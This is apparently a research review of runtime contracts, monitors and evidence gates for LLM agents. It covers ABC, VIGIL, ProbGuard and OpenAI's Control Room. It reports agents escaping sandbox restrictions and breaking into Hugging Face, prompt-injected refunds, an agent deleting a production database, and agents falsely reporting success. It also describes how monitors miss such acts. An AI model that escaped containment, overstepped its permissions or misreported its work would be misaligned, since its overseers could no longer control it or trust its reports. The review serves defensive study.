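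In the other 18% of the missed AgentDojo attacks, the agent did make a harmful call, but every argument was a legitimate value. At the shop, a planted note might get the agent to refund a real order when the customer had asked only about delivery. The refund would go to the account on file, and the amount would be within the limit. To catch this, the monitor would have to compare the refund with what the customer wanted, which usually takes a language model, and language models make errors.

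Some rules depend on facts that the monitor doesn't have. The τ²-bench contracts leave out rules that need the database, so a run can pass all 37 and still break the policy. Database queries like Agent-C's make this gap easier to close than the previous two, but someone has to build and maintain the connection for each rule.

Events can also go unrecorded, as when VIGIL missed the deletion inside the archive script. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, which handles a file deletion whether the agent requests it directly or through a script. Its rules can require one operation to come after another and can track data from particular files. A check at any level must run where the agent cannot alter it.

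Sometimes the rule needed to block an action doesn't exist. Li and colleagues applied VIGIL to 216 runs that used skills released by companies and open-source projects, and confirmed 34 violations among its 44 alerts. An NVIDIA skill for submitting jobs to a computing cluster set no limit on retries, so after a failure the agent kept submitting jobs that cost money. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. A contract compiled faithfully from that skill's documentation would have allowed all those submissions, and VIGIL could flag them only under a rule from another source.

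### Rules written wrongly

Writing contracts by hand is slow, so most of these systems have a language model draft them. The drafts are nearly always well formed. *ActPlane* reports that a model turned 607 written policies into rules in 34 minutes, and all of them compiled, though two needed another attempt. But a rule that compiles can still be wrong, for example if it sets a refund limit of $420 instead of $42.

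The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between formulas that are valid in form and formulas that have the right meaning. Across the studies it covers, over 90% of the temporal logic formulas that models wrote were valid in form, but for open-ended tasks, no study got the share of formulas with the wrong meaning below 10%. Breaking a long requirement into parts and asking whoever wrote it about ambiguous wording both reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. If one draft in ten was wrong, a company with 40 contracts would start with about four faulty rules and no indication of which they were.

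Wang and colleagues measured how such errors affected enforcement. They asked OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, to write AgentSpec rules from a few examples, and tested the rules on new cases. For the coding agent, the rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs. Some rules failed because they copied the examples too closely. If the examples named certain sensitive files, the rule protected those files but not similar ones beside them.

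The results for the household robot are harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues describe 95.56% both as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped and as the rules' precision, meaning the share of alarms that were correct. They also report a recall of 70.96%, which in the usual sense of the word would mean that the rules caught only about 71% of the risky actions. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant. For a driving agent, the drafted rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, and one rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. Newer models would probably do better, but the mistakes come partly from vague requirements, which even a better model would have to guess at.

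Like ContrAgent, the system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates each finished rule back into ordinary language, but its translator never receives the original policy, so it can't use it to fill in what the rule left out. Comparing the translation with the policy should then reveal a dropped word such as "bulk".

Back-translation can only check rules that exist, so it misses omitted ones. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) applied it to 1,148 access rules that a model had drawn from 714 sentences. In the most common error, the model read a sentence that granted a permission or imposed a duty but recorded only that one thing belonged to a group, which left nothing to translate back. A simple fixed test for this pattern flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were real errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for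 Agentic Systems* deals with omissions by numbering every requirement in the policy and tying each rule to one of them, so a requirement with no rule is easy to spot.

People still do the final check in most of this work. Xiao and colleagues inspected their drafted contracts before using them, so their results do not cover fully automatic drafting. For *ActPlane*, two language-model agents cross-checked all 607 policies and people reviewed 100. Reviewers can reasonably spend more time on rules that block actions than on rules that only notify someone. In *ActPlane*'s collection, 66% of clauses only notify.

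### Enforcement in use in 2026

Commercial agents already have places where a contract could be enforced. Li and colleagues point to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a hook can deny a tool call before it runs. They class Microsoft's 2026 control standard for agents and NVIDIA's OpenShell with systems that restrict an agent's access to files, credentials, processes and the network. These limits are useful, but they don't check whether the agent validated a file before using it. Many written rules aren't enforced at all. For example, under one rule in a Databricks skill, the agent must stop if the skill's command-line program is out of date. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the version check didn't confirm a suitable version, but the agent issued the commands anyway. Stand-in tools recorded the commands, so no real system was affected.

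In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since described its controls in more detail, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines behind network barriers, and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It also uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

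OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt mechanism, which is the part of this system closest to a runtime contract. Its one rule, enforced across the company's research, is that a job gets no model output without a valid authorisation. Each job receives an identifier when it starts, and the software that runs the model checks that the job's authorisation is still valid before the model produces anything. When a person or a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws the authorisation, and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all requests fail.

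*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because research code is scattered across teams and changes often, while all of it has to go through a few common routes to reach a model. A stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system reuses stored authorisations instead of looking them up for every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's ordinary code may keep running after a stop, but it can get nothing more from the model.

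All of these details come from OpenAI's description of its own design. CIOL notes that the company has not released independent test results, a count of the jobs it has stopped, or a figure for stops ordered by mistake. The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to intervene, and noticing the problem can take much longer.

OpenAI has released a few measurements of that earlier stage. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the July incident with its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors after studying that incident, so the replay has some of the same weakness as ContrAgent's trace-learned contracts. A second case is better evidence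 because it happened live. In September, a model in training used a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. By then the model had been online for some time. To block it, a contract on network access would have had to refuse the connection before it opened.

OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent's session and ask the user to review it. The company replayed a small set of past misbehaviour and found that its new safeguards caught considerably more than before. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gave no rates, so nobody can compare this result with those for ContrAgent or VIGIL.

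OpenAI said in August 2026 that this kind of monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. ContrAgent's check takes a fraction of a millisecond, but it can only enforce rules that someone has thought to write, and the agents that reached Hugging Face did so through weaknesses that OpenAI had not found.

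## Contracts that allow small violations and repair them

A monitor that blocks every violation works well for a refund limit but is too strict for some of the shop's other rules. The shop may want its agent to stay courteous, but few managers would cut off a customer because the agent sent one curt message. Agent Behavioral Contracts (ABC), a framework Bhardwaj published in February 2026, lets an agent break such rules as long as it soon follows them again.

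An ABC contract starts with preconditions, which must hold before the session begins (for example, the customer has logged in). Invariants must hold for the state of the session at every step, and a separate set of limits restricts the agent's actions, for example by capping what it may spend. Whoever writes the contract marks each invariant and limit as hard or soft. A single violation of a hard invariant or limit breaks the contract. For soft ones, the contract can list recovery actions, such as prompting the model again, handing the session to a person, or ending it.

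### How much deviation a contract permits

Three numbers set the tolerance: a probability p, a permitted deviation δ and a recovery window of k steps. Provided that the preconditions hold, the agent must do two things, each with probability at least p. It must keep every hard rule at every step. And whenever the share of soft rules it keeps falls below 1 − δ, it must bring that share back to at least 1 − δ within k steps. Bhardwaj calls this (p, δ, k)-satisfaction. If C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) are the shares of hard and soft rules the agent keeps at step t, and T is the last step, the conditions are:

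P(C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T) ≥ p

P(for every t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ) ≥ p

An agent can meet this definition and still break soft rules often. Suppose the shop has ten soft rules and sets δ to 0.1 and k to 3. The agent can break one rule at every step, since following 90% of them is enough. It can also break all ten for three steps, follow nine at the fourth, and then repeat the cycle. All soft rules count equally under the definition, so the shop should probably make any rule that matters to it a hard one.

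ABC can check a rule about tone by comparing a tone score with a threshold, but another program, usually a machine-learning model, has to supply the score. ContrAgent's tests don't depend on a model's judgment, so they can check little about tone.

### What recovery changes

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that has a 99% chance of complying at each step of a 100-step session. If the steps are independent, the probability of a session with no violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. If recovery repairs 95% of violations within the window, each step has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of an unrepaired violation. The probability that recovery repairs every violation in the session is then at least 1 − 100 × 0.0005 = 0.95.

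The 0.366 is the probability that a session has no violations, while the 0.95 also includes sessions in which every violation is repaired. The agent with recovery still averages one violation per session, and repair can't undo some effects, such as a customer having read a rude message.

The lemma behind both figures assumes independent steps, but only the first figure depends on that assumption. If violations cluster in a few difficult sessions, far more than 36.6% of sessions will have no violations. The 0.95 figure still holds with clustering, because adding up the probabilities can only overstate the risk. But it holds only if the 99% and 95% rates are accurate for the sessions in question, and a repair rate measured on easy cases would be too high for hard ones.

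According to Bhardwaj's paper, recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay, but only the bound is linear. If steps are independent, the exact probability that recovery repairs every violation in 100 steps is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.951. This probability also decays exponentially, but about twenty times more slowly than the probability of a session with no violations. It falls to 0.368 after 2,000 steps, about the same as the probability of a clean session after 100.

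ABC defines recovery only for soft rules, so hard rules don't benefit from it. An agent that keeps its hard rules at 99% of steps has a 0.366 chance of completing 100 steps without breaking the contract. To raise that chance to 0.99, it would have to comply at about 99.99% of steps. If an action is irreversible, such as a refund, the harness has to refuse the call before it runs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that some agent frameworks don't allow this, because they only let the software withhold a tool's result after the tool has run.

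### What the experiments measured

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in four experiments. In the main one, seven models from six companies acted as a financial adviser in 420 conversations of six turns each. In half of the conversations, the agent's prompt included the contract's rules, and after a soft violation, the system prompted it once more with a correction. In the other half, the agent received neither. GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven models tested, judged all the conversations against the same twelve rules.

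| Model | Hard rules kept, with contract | Hard rules kept, without | Soft rules kept, with contract | Soft rules kept, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 91.4% | 81.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.2% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 98.7% |
| Mean of all seven | 97.3% | 96.1% | 82.9% | 98.2% |

The paper's summary gives hard compliance as 88–100%, which is the average share of hard rules kept. Mistral Large 3 still committed 4.23 hard violations per contracted session, and by ABC's own definition any one of them breaks the contract. This happened because the system corrected only soft violations and just logged hard ones, according to the description of the experiment's controls. The hard-rule figures therefore show how well models follow rules in a prompt, but are little evidence of how well a harness that refuses forbidden actions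 would enforce them. For five of the seven models, the contract made no statistically significant difference to hard compliance.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' main claim is that contracted agents detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that the uncontracted baseline missed. The baseline had no detector, so it would miss any violation. They later conceded that it detects almost none "by construction" and that the comparison measures the value of having instruments.

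The original experiment also ran the uncontracted transcripts through the evaluator afterwards, and found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session. If the evaluator worked equally well on both halves, the agents without a contract broke fewer soft rules, and adding the contract made their behaviour worse. If it didn't, the comparison can't show how the contract affected behaviour. Either way, the results don't fit Bhardwaj's comparison of the contract to a test suite that reveals bugs already in a program, because the same tests found almost none in the uncontracted half. GPT-5.2 had 6.07 soft violations per six-turn contracted session, with hardly any variation. This suggests that a single soft rule failed on almost every turn, perhaps because of how the contracted sessions were set up.

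The reported recovery rates of 17–100% come from a second experiment with four models and twelve-turn sessions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 recovered every time, Llama 3.3 70B half the time and Mistral Large 3 in 17% of cases. With a 17% recovery rate, the bound in the worked example drops from 0.95 to 0.17. The rates depend on the experiment's corrective prompts. By default, ABC's software only reports a soft violation, and deployers must write the recovery actions themselves.

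Another experiment removed parts of the contract to measure what each contributed. Without recovery, a combined reliability score fell by about 0.21 on average, which the paper treats as evidence that recovery matters. However, the score includes a term for recovery, and the number of soft violations didn't change for any of the four models. The paper describes 600 independent sessions, but many averages match to the last reported digit across conditions, which is unlikely if the sessions were independent. The experiment also used about 5,200 tokens per session, compared with about 24,500 in the main experiment, even though sessions in both had the same number of turns. Both facts would fit a single set of 120 sessions scored in five ways.

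Hard compliance held up fairly well under attack. Bhardwaj tested four models in 720 sessions, half of them under contract, and introduced an adversarial message at the third turn. Hard compliance in the contracted sessions then ranged from 91.1% to 100%. The paper gives no matching hard-compliance figures for the uncontracted agents, so the models' training may explain the result. Microsoft Azure's default content filter also blocked 40–60% of legitimate multi-turn sessions because terms in the contract, such as "prohibited", triggered it. Bhardwaj had to soften the wording and use a less restrictive filter.

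### Drift over a session

Over a long session, an agent may gradually move away from its instructions, for instance by becoming more casual or volunteering information it should withhold. ABC tracks this behavioural drift with a score D between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of two parts. The first is the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking. The second compares the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in a well-behaved reference session, and should give warning before the agent breaks a rule.

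Bhardwaj assumes that drift follows this equation:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which drift builds up without recovery, and γ is the strength of recovery, which reduces drift in proportion to its size. The last term adds random noise of size σ. The noise averages to zero, so the mean drift m changes at the rate α − γm and approaches α/γ from either side. If drift built up at 0.02 per step and recovery removed a fifth of it per step, the mean would settle at 0.1.

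The condition γ > α, which the paper emphasizes, guarantees almost nothing. It keeps mean drift below 1, but D cannot exceed 1 by definition, so a contract could meet the condition with an average drift of 0.99. Another formula in the paper is more useful because it gives the γ needed to keep drift under a chosen limit with a chosen probability. To apply it, a team would need to know α and σ and have reason to believe the equation.

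The twelve-turn sessions give little support for the drift equation, which predicts that mean drift changes fastest at the start and then levels off. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other three models also drifted more in the second half. Bhardwaj reads the results as confirmation because drift stayed below an alert threshold, but the sessions were too short to show where it would settle. The experiment has no drift score for agents without contracts, so it can't show that contracts reduced drift. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* states that it carries over the drift equation without testing it.

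The early-warning part of the drift score seems to have added nothing. In the main experiment, every model's score equals the average of its shortfalls in hard and soft compliance, to within rounding. For example, Mistral Large 3 fell short by 11.8% and 19.0%, which average 15.4%, and its drift score was 0.154. Calculated the same way, the average score would have been about 0.03 for agents without contracts, compared with 0.10 for agents with them, although the doubts about the soft-rule counts also apply to this comparison.

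### Chains of agents

ABC also covers agents that pass work to one another. Two contracts combine safely if the first agent's output meets the second's preconditions, the second contract forbids nothing that the first allows, and recovery by the first agent doesn't spoil what it hands over. The chain's reliability is then at least the product of the reliabilities of its agents and handoffs. If five agents each keep their contracts 95% of the time and four handoffs each work 98% of the time, this lower bound is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714.

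Multiplying in this way assumes that agents fail independently once the handoff itself is sound. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption on retail and financial tasks in which one agent handed over to another. They ran 18,000 tasks, 6,000 of them with two copies of the same mid-sized model, Mistral Small. On those 6,000 tasks, the first copy failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If the failures were independent, both copies would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one copy failed, the other also failed 90.0% of the time. The pattern also appeared when the agents worked separately, so it is not only a result of early mistakes spoiling later work. Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association, and whether the new model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

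When every agent in a chain must succeed, shared failures make the chain more likely to succeed than the product of the agents' individual success rates predicts. The product predicts that both copies succeed on 38% of tasks, but they did on 60%. Bhardwaj had warned that the product would be too optimistic for agents that share a model, and the later paper corrects this. Shared failures are dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the shop has a second copy of the same model review each refund, it should expect the reviewer to miss most of the first copy's mistakes.

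Adding up the failure probabilities gives a guarantee that does not need the independence assumption. For the five-agent chain this guarantee is 0.67, only slightly below 0.714. For weaker agents it can be useless, since four agents that each succeed 75% of the time get a guarantee of zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together and finding the worst overall result compatible with those measurements. In a test with four agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. Data on single agents and pairs supported a guarantee of 24.6%, and adding data on triples raised it to 41.2%. Such a guarantee no longer holds when the model or the kind of task changes.

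### The claim of theoretical necessity

Bhardwaj calls runtime enforcement "a theoretical necessity", citing a theorem from *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The theorem concerns a society of agents that repeatedly generate text, select some of it by their own standards, and train only on that selection. If no information about human standards of safety enters after the start, then the information the agents' weights carry about those standards can never increase. Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that it will decline, because each round trains on a finite sample, and safe behaviour missing from the sample is not reinforced.

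The shop's agent doesn't fit this description, because its weights stay fixed while it works. Its behaviour may still drift as the conversation grows, but the theorem doesn't cover that. The paper presenting the theorem calls for external oversight or new ways of preserving safety, not contracts in particular, and further training on human judgments would also break the isolation. A contract that blocked actions would change the retraining loop only if it also kept the blocked outputs out of the training data. The better argument for enforcement is that, in practice, trained models still break rules.

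### Predicting violations from past runs

ABC's contract fixes the tolerances in advance, and its drift equation assumes how the agent will behave. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; first named Pro2Guard) instead estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. It uses true-or-false tests to reduce each moment of a run to a simple state, such as "stove on, agent in the kitchen", and counts how often one state followed another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every transition that makes sense, so that it doesn't treat rare ones as impossible.

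During a new run, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so ProbGuard warns the agent while it can still turn off the stove. This approach inherently produces false positives. If the estimate is right, 86 of 100 such runs would have stayed safe without the warning.

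In tests with a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It warned of every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. But at the same threshold, one warning about a red light came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to be useful.

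ProbGuard's driving models came from only 30 runs per scenario, fewer than its formal accuracy guarantee requires. Even with enough runs, the estimates describe the agent and environment that produced them, so changing the agent's model or introducing a new kind of attack could make them wrong. The milder intervention for the household agent only adds a message to its prompt, which the model can ignore. The stricter one halts the agent, but its timing still depends on these estimates.

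## Requiring evidence that the work was done

A monitor that only blocks actions cannot make an agent act, as in Schneider's example of the paid seller. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that her $42 is on its way but never calls the refund tool. The agent has not broken the rules against unapproved payments and payments above the limit, because it has paid nothing. For this reason, Ng and colleagues divide a runtime contract into two halves. The preventive half blocks dangerous actions, like the monitors described so far. The evidential half requires the harness to accept a task as complete only when the record of the run contains proof that a program can check without trusting the model.

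### How often agents wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs from τ²-bench by eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those (36% of failures, or about 6% of all runs) they still claimed success in their last message. False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline setting and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check suppresses false claims, though one such setting is too few to establish the cause.

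Coding agents have the same problem. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one combination of agent and model reported success on all of its tasks, but manual checks confirmed success on only 57%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports that agents had written for real developers.

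Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which the agent admitted a mistake after a user objected. In two of them, the agent's claim followed real checks that didn't support it. In the first, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place. In the second, it reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" because of a health check on the previous version.

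### Hard and soft evidence

Ng and colleagues want the harness to keep the trajectory as a sequence of events. Each event has a type (such as a file write or a tool result), a time, some content and a hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data, and any change to the data almost certainly produces a different string. Each event's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

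Here eᵢ must mean the event's type, time and content, since a hash cannot be an input to itself. The result is a hash chain, so if someone alters an early event, its hash and every later hash no longer match.

An event is hard evidence for a claim if a deterministic program can accept or reject the claim using the event and outside reference data, without access to the model's internal state. All other evidence is soft. For example, the payment provider's record of a refund is hard evidence, while the model's statement "I have refunded $42" and any reasoning it writes beforehand are soft. An evidence chain is a selection of events from the trajectory that includes accepted hard evidence for every requirement of the task. If the harness cannot assemble one, it does not accept the task as complete.

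The list of requirements can be short. For an email that cites court cases, the only requirement might be to look up each case in an outside database. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. The agent claimed to be finished after 8, but a separate check of the cells kept the task open until all 21 were filled in.

A hash chain can reveal later tampering with an event, but it doesn't show that the event's content is true. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) point out in *Bounded Loops* that the scheme contains no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash. The last entry, which usually holds the verdict, is the easiest to alter because no later entry depends on it. The remedy is to copy the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as a separate logging service. Ng and colleagues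 write that a hash chain makes forgery as hard as forging the verifier, but forgery is much easier than that without an outside copy.

### A code patch, event by event

In Ng and colleagues' main example, a developer reports a bug and an agent proposes a patch. The preventive half confines the agent to a sandbox with no network access. The agent may read, write, search and run tests freely, but needs a person's approval to delete files or push code. The evidential half requires four events. For each requirement, the last column of the table gives a false "done" that, by the definitions, the requirement would expose.

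| Required event | What it establishes | A false "done" that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| File write | The exact change, compared with the file before the edit | The agent describes a fix but never edits the file |
| Test command | The developer's test suite ran, and when | The agent writes that the tests pass but never runs them |
| Test result | The suite's exit code and output | The tests fail, and the agent calls the failures unrelated |
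| Commit | The tested change is the one submitted | The agent edits the file again after the tests pass |

The agent can't satisfy the third requirement by typing fake test output, because the harness would record that as a message from the model. But it could run a script that prints a convincing result, so the harness must also check which command ran and whether the test files are the developer's own.

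The fourth requirement corresponds to a practice at MewDesign, the design software company where Pang, Chen and colleagues work. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), they report that an approval or test result there counts only for the exact version of the code it refers to. Over about three days of records, five proposed changes reached the point of release to a test environment. Three went ahead and two stopped. In one case, a new edit arrived after approval, and the system refused to reuse the old approval and test results. Pang and colleagues treat this only as a sign that the method is feasible, because they had no comparison group and saw just one such refusal.

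Requiring the four events would not have caught the agent that pushed its code to the wrong place, because it had edited the files, run the tests, passed them and committed the result. Catching it would take a fifth requirement, that the developer's own pull request (the proposed change under review) contains the commit.

Ng and colleagues also overstate what the example shows about attacks. They write that even if an attacker defeated every preventive layer, the gate would reject a patch that leaks secrets, because the agent could not produce a valid test run for it. But a patch can both fix the bug and leak a secret, and it would still pass an ordinary test suite. If the leak happens during the run, rejecting the patch afterwards does not undo it.

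### What the four audits show

For their first audit, Ng and colleagues collected 52 publicly reported AI incidents from March 2016 to January 2026, using research papers, security disclosures, news reports and incident databases. They judged whether a working harness could have blocked or contained each one. They coded 40 as fully preventable, 11 as partly preventable, and one as mainly a problem with the model's own goals. That last incident involved CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy.

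The figure of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks. Ng and colleagues knew how each incident had ended, and it is easy to name a rule that would have stopped a known failure. They also assumed that the added layer would work, although the layers they counted include input and output filters, which miss some attacks. They did not examine whether better training would have prevented the same incidents. The paper gives no rate of agreement between independent coders. Failures that training prevented never became news, so a collection of public failures cannot show which approach prevents more.

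The second audit covers 32 cases in which a system claimed to have finished or to be correct and was wrong. One of them is disputed. The other 31 each had a known true answer and two independent sources. For each case, Ng and colleagues named the smallest piece of evidence that would have exposed the false claim:

| Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Lookup of a citation or source | 8 |
| Captured log | 8 |
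| Test run | 7 |
| Human approval | 5 |
| Check of an external system | 3 |
| Screenshot | 1 |

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Looking up the decisions would have shown that they didn't exist. In five of the table's cases, however, the remedy depends on a person's judgment, which limits the approach. Ng and colleagues also accept that a check on completion comes too late for destructive actions, such as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Because the audit includes only false completions, it can't be used to estimate how common they are or how often a gate would reject work that was actually done.

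The third audit scored 12 agent systems on their public documentation. Eleven capture tool output and nine capture file changes, but only two have a full gate on submission, and four more have a partial one. One of the two is GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which relies on the tests a project runs on each pull request. The other, OSWorld, is a benchmark, so only one of the 11 products has a full gate. A company might have a gate it hasn't documented, and products change quickly. Still, this audit involves less guesswork than the survey of incidents, and it supports the modest conclusion that most of these products already recorded much of the necessary evidence and left users to check it.

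The fourth audit searched the titles of all 28,560 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three large machine-learning conferences. Among titles that matched keywords for alignment, 58–64% concerned training and 5–8% concerned safeguards in deployment. Ng and colleagues put the ratio at between 8 and 12 to 1. They give ranges because some conference pages loaded only partially. Titles also don't always show what a paper is about, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that much work on harnesses appears in product documentation and technical reports. The audit measures what these conferences publish, which is weak evidence of which methods work.

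### The argument against relying on training

None of the audits compares a trained model with a harness. Ng and colleagues' claim that training is structurally insufficient, however good models become, rests on a separate argument with five parts:

- Training optimises a learned approximation of what people want, and a model can exploit the difference. A rule that a person must approve every shell command is exact.
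- Training data is finite, while users and attackers can send anything.
- A model's account of its own behaviour may be false, while a record of its actions can be replayed.
- A plausible answer may still be wrong, so it needs an outside check.
- Training is a single layer, with nothing behind it if it fails.

They add two historical parallels. Computer security stopped relying on trusted components and added layers of defence around them, and experimental science stopped relying on an investigator's reputation and began to require methods and data.

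These are good reasons to doubt that training can guarantee any particular action, but they don't show that training contributes little to safety, which is a question for experiments. Several also apply to the harness. A classifier that filters inputs has finite training data too, and Ng and colleagues concede that such filters are fragile in similar ways. A test suite is also an approximation, since code can pass the tests and still contain the bug. A wrong patch that passes a weak test goes unnoticed, although Ng and colleagues argue that when someone games a written rule, the violation is visible and fixable within hours, while a model that exploits its training signal does so silently.

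They consider the objection that a very capable system might get around any external limit, so everything depends on its goals. They reply that the same capability would let it deceive its evaluators during training, so verification remains necessary. This is a fair reply to anyone who would rely on alignment alone, but it doesn't show that the harness would contain such a system. They say elsewhere that their contract constrains actions and submissions, and that goals are out of scope.

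They answer the objection that training and harnesses complement each other by saying that a model's training gives general guidance, but enforceable rules should govern actions with serious consequences. Most people who work on training could accept that, and it is a much milder position than saying that safety does not belong in the model. They also argue that systems already keep logs and run tests, so the main expense is writing the requirements once for each kind of task. Experience suggests that such checks also need a lot of repair.

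### Checks that accept wrong work

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a gate with a bad verifier is a bad gate. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. They cite an earlier study of three systems, which found that on average 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) also summarises that study.

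Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later found a higher figure in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote stronger tests for about half of the problems and applied them to 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One problem required a program to convert passwords to text before using them. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

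Stricter tests can also reject good work. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues first found 53 problems whose new tests depended on details of the reference solution, and had to revise or remove those tests. OpenAI describes the same fault in tests from pull requests, which arises because developers write those tests to validate one specific change. The 19.78% figure therefore depends on the revised tests being fair.

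A patch that passes the tests may still not be acceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

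In Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, a separate check that the agent cannot edit decides whether the work is finished, regardless of what the agent claims. They tested the checks in a catalogue of 69 automated tasks and found 47 defects in code that had already passed review and shipped. One check on a set of accounts required only that debits equal credits and every transaction have a category, so an empty ledger passed. Another was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the names of law reports on its list, so it never examined fake cases cited to any other report. This check failed even though it was deterministic and external to the model, and a citation lookup is Ng and colleagues' standard example of hard evidence.

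After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately spoiled pieces of work. Bhardwaj and colleagues then spoiled work in a new way, removing the content but keeping the structure, and the unchanged checks accepted 14 of 60 pieces (23.3%). The earlier result therefore showed only that the checks could now catch the faults that had guided the repairs.

### Work with no checkable standard

No program can prove that an apology to a customer is sincere or well judged. Ng and colleagues leave such tasks outside the contract until they affect the world. The agent may draft the apology freely, but before the agent could send it, the harness would require the right recipient, the approved text and attachments, and a link to the approval. Where no standard exists, the harness refers any action that cannot safely be repeated to a person. The harness can then prove that the approved apology reached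 the right customer, but the quality of the apology depends on whoever approved it.

A second model could judge the work instead, but its verdict would be soft evidence. Advani used several prompts to test five models as judges of whether an agent had finished. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because they took confident closing language as a sign of success. Those models are now old. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

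Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to use a judge without weakening a gate. The harness accepts the work only if both the judge and the deterministic check accept it, which is also how ContrAgent combines its contracts. Even if an attacker manipulates the judge, the judge can only add rejections, though it may reject some good work.

### Tying authority to the evidence

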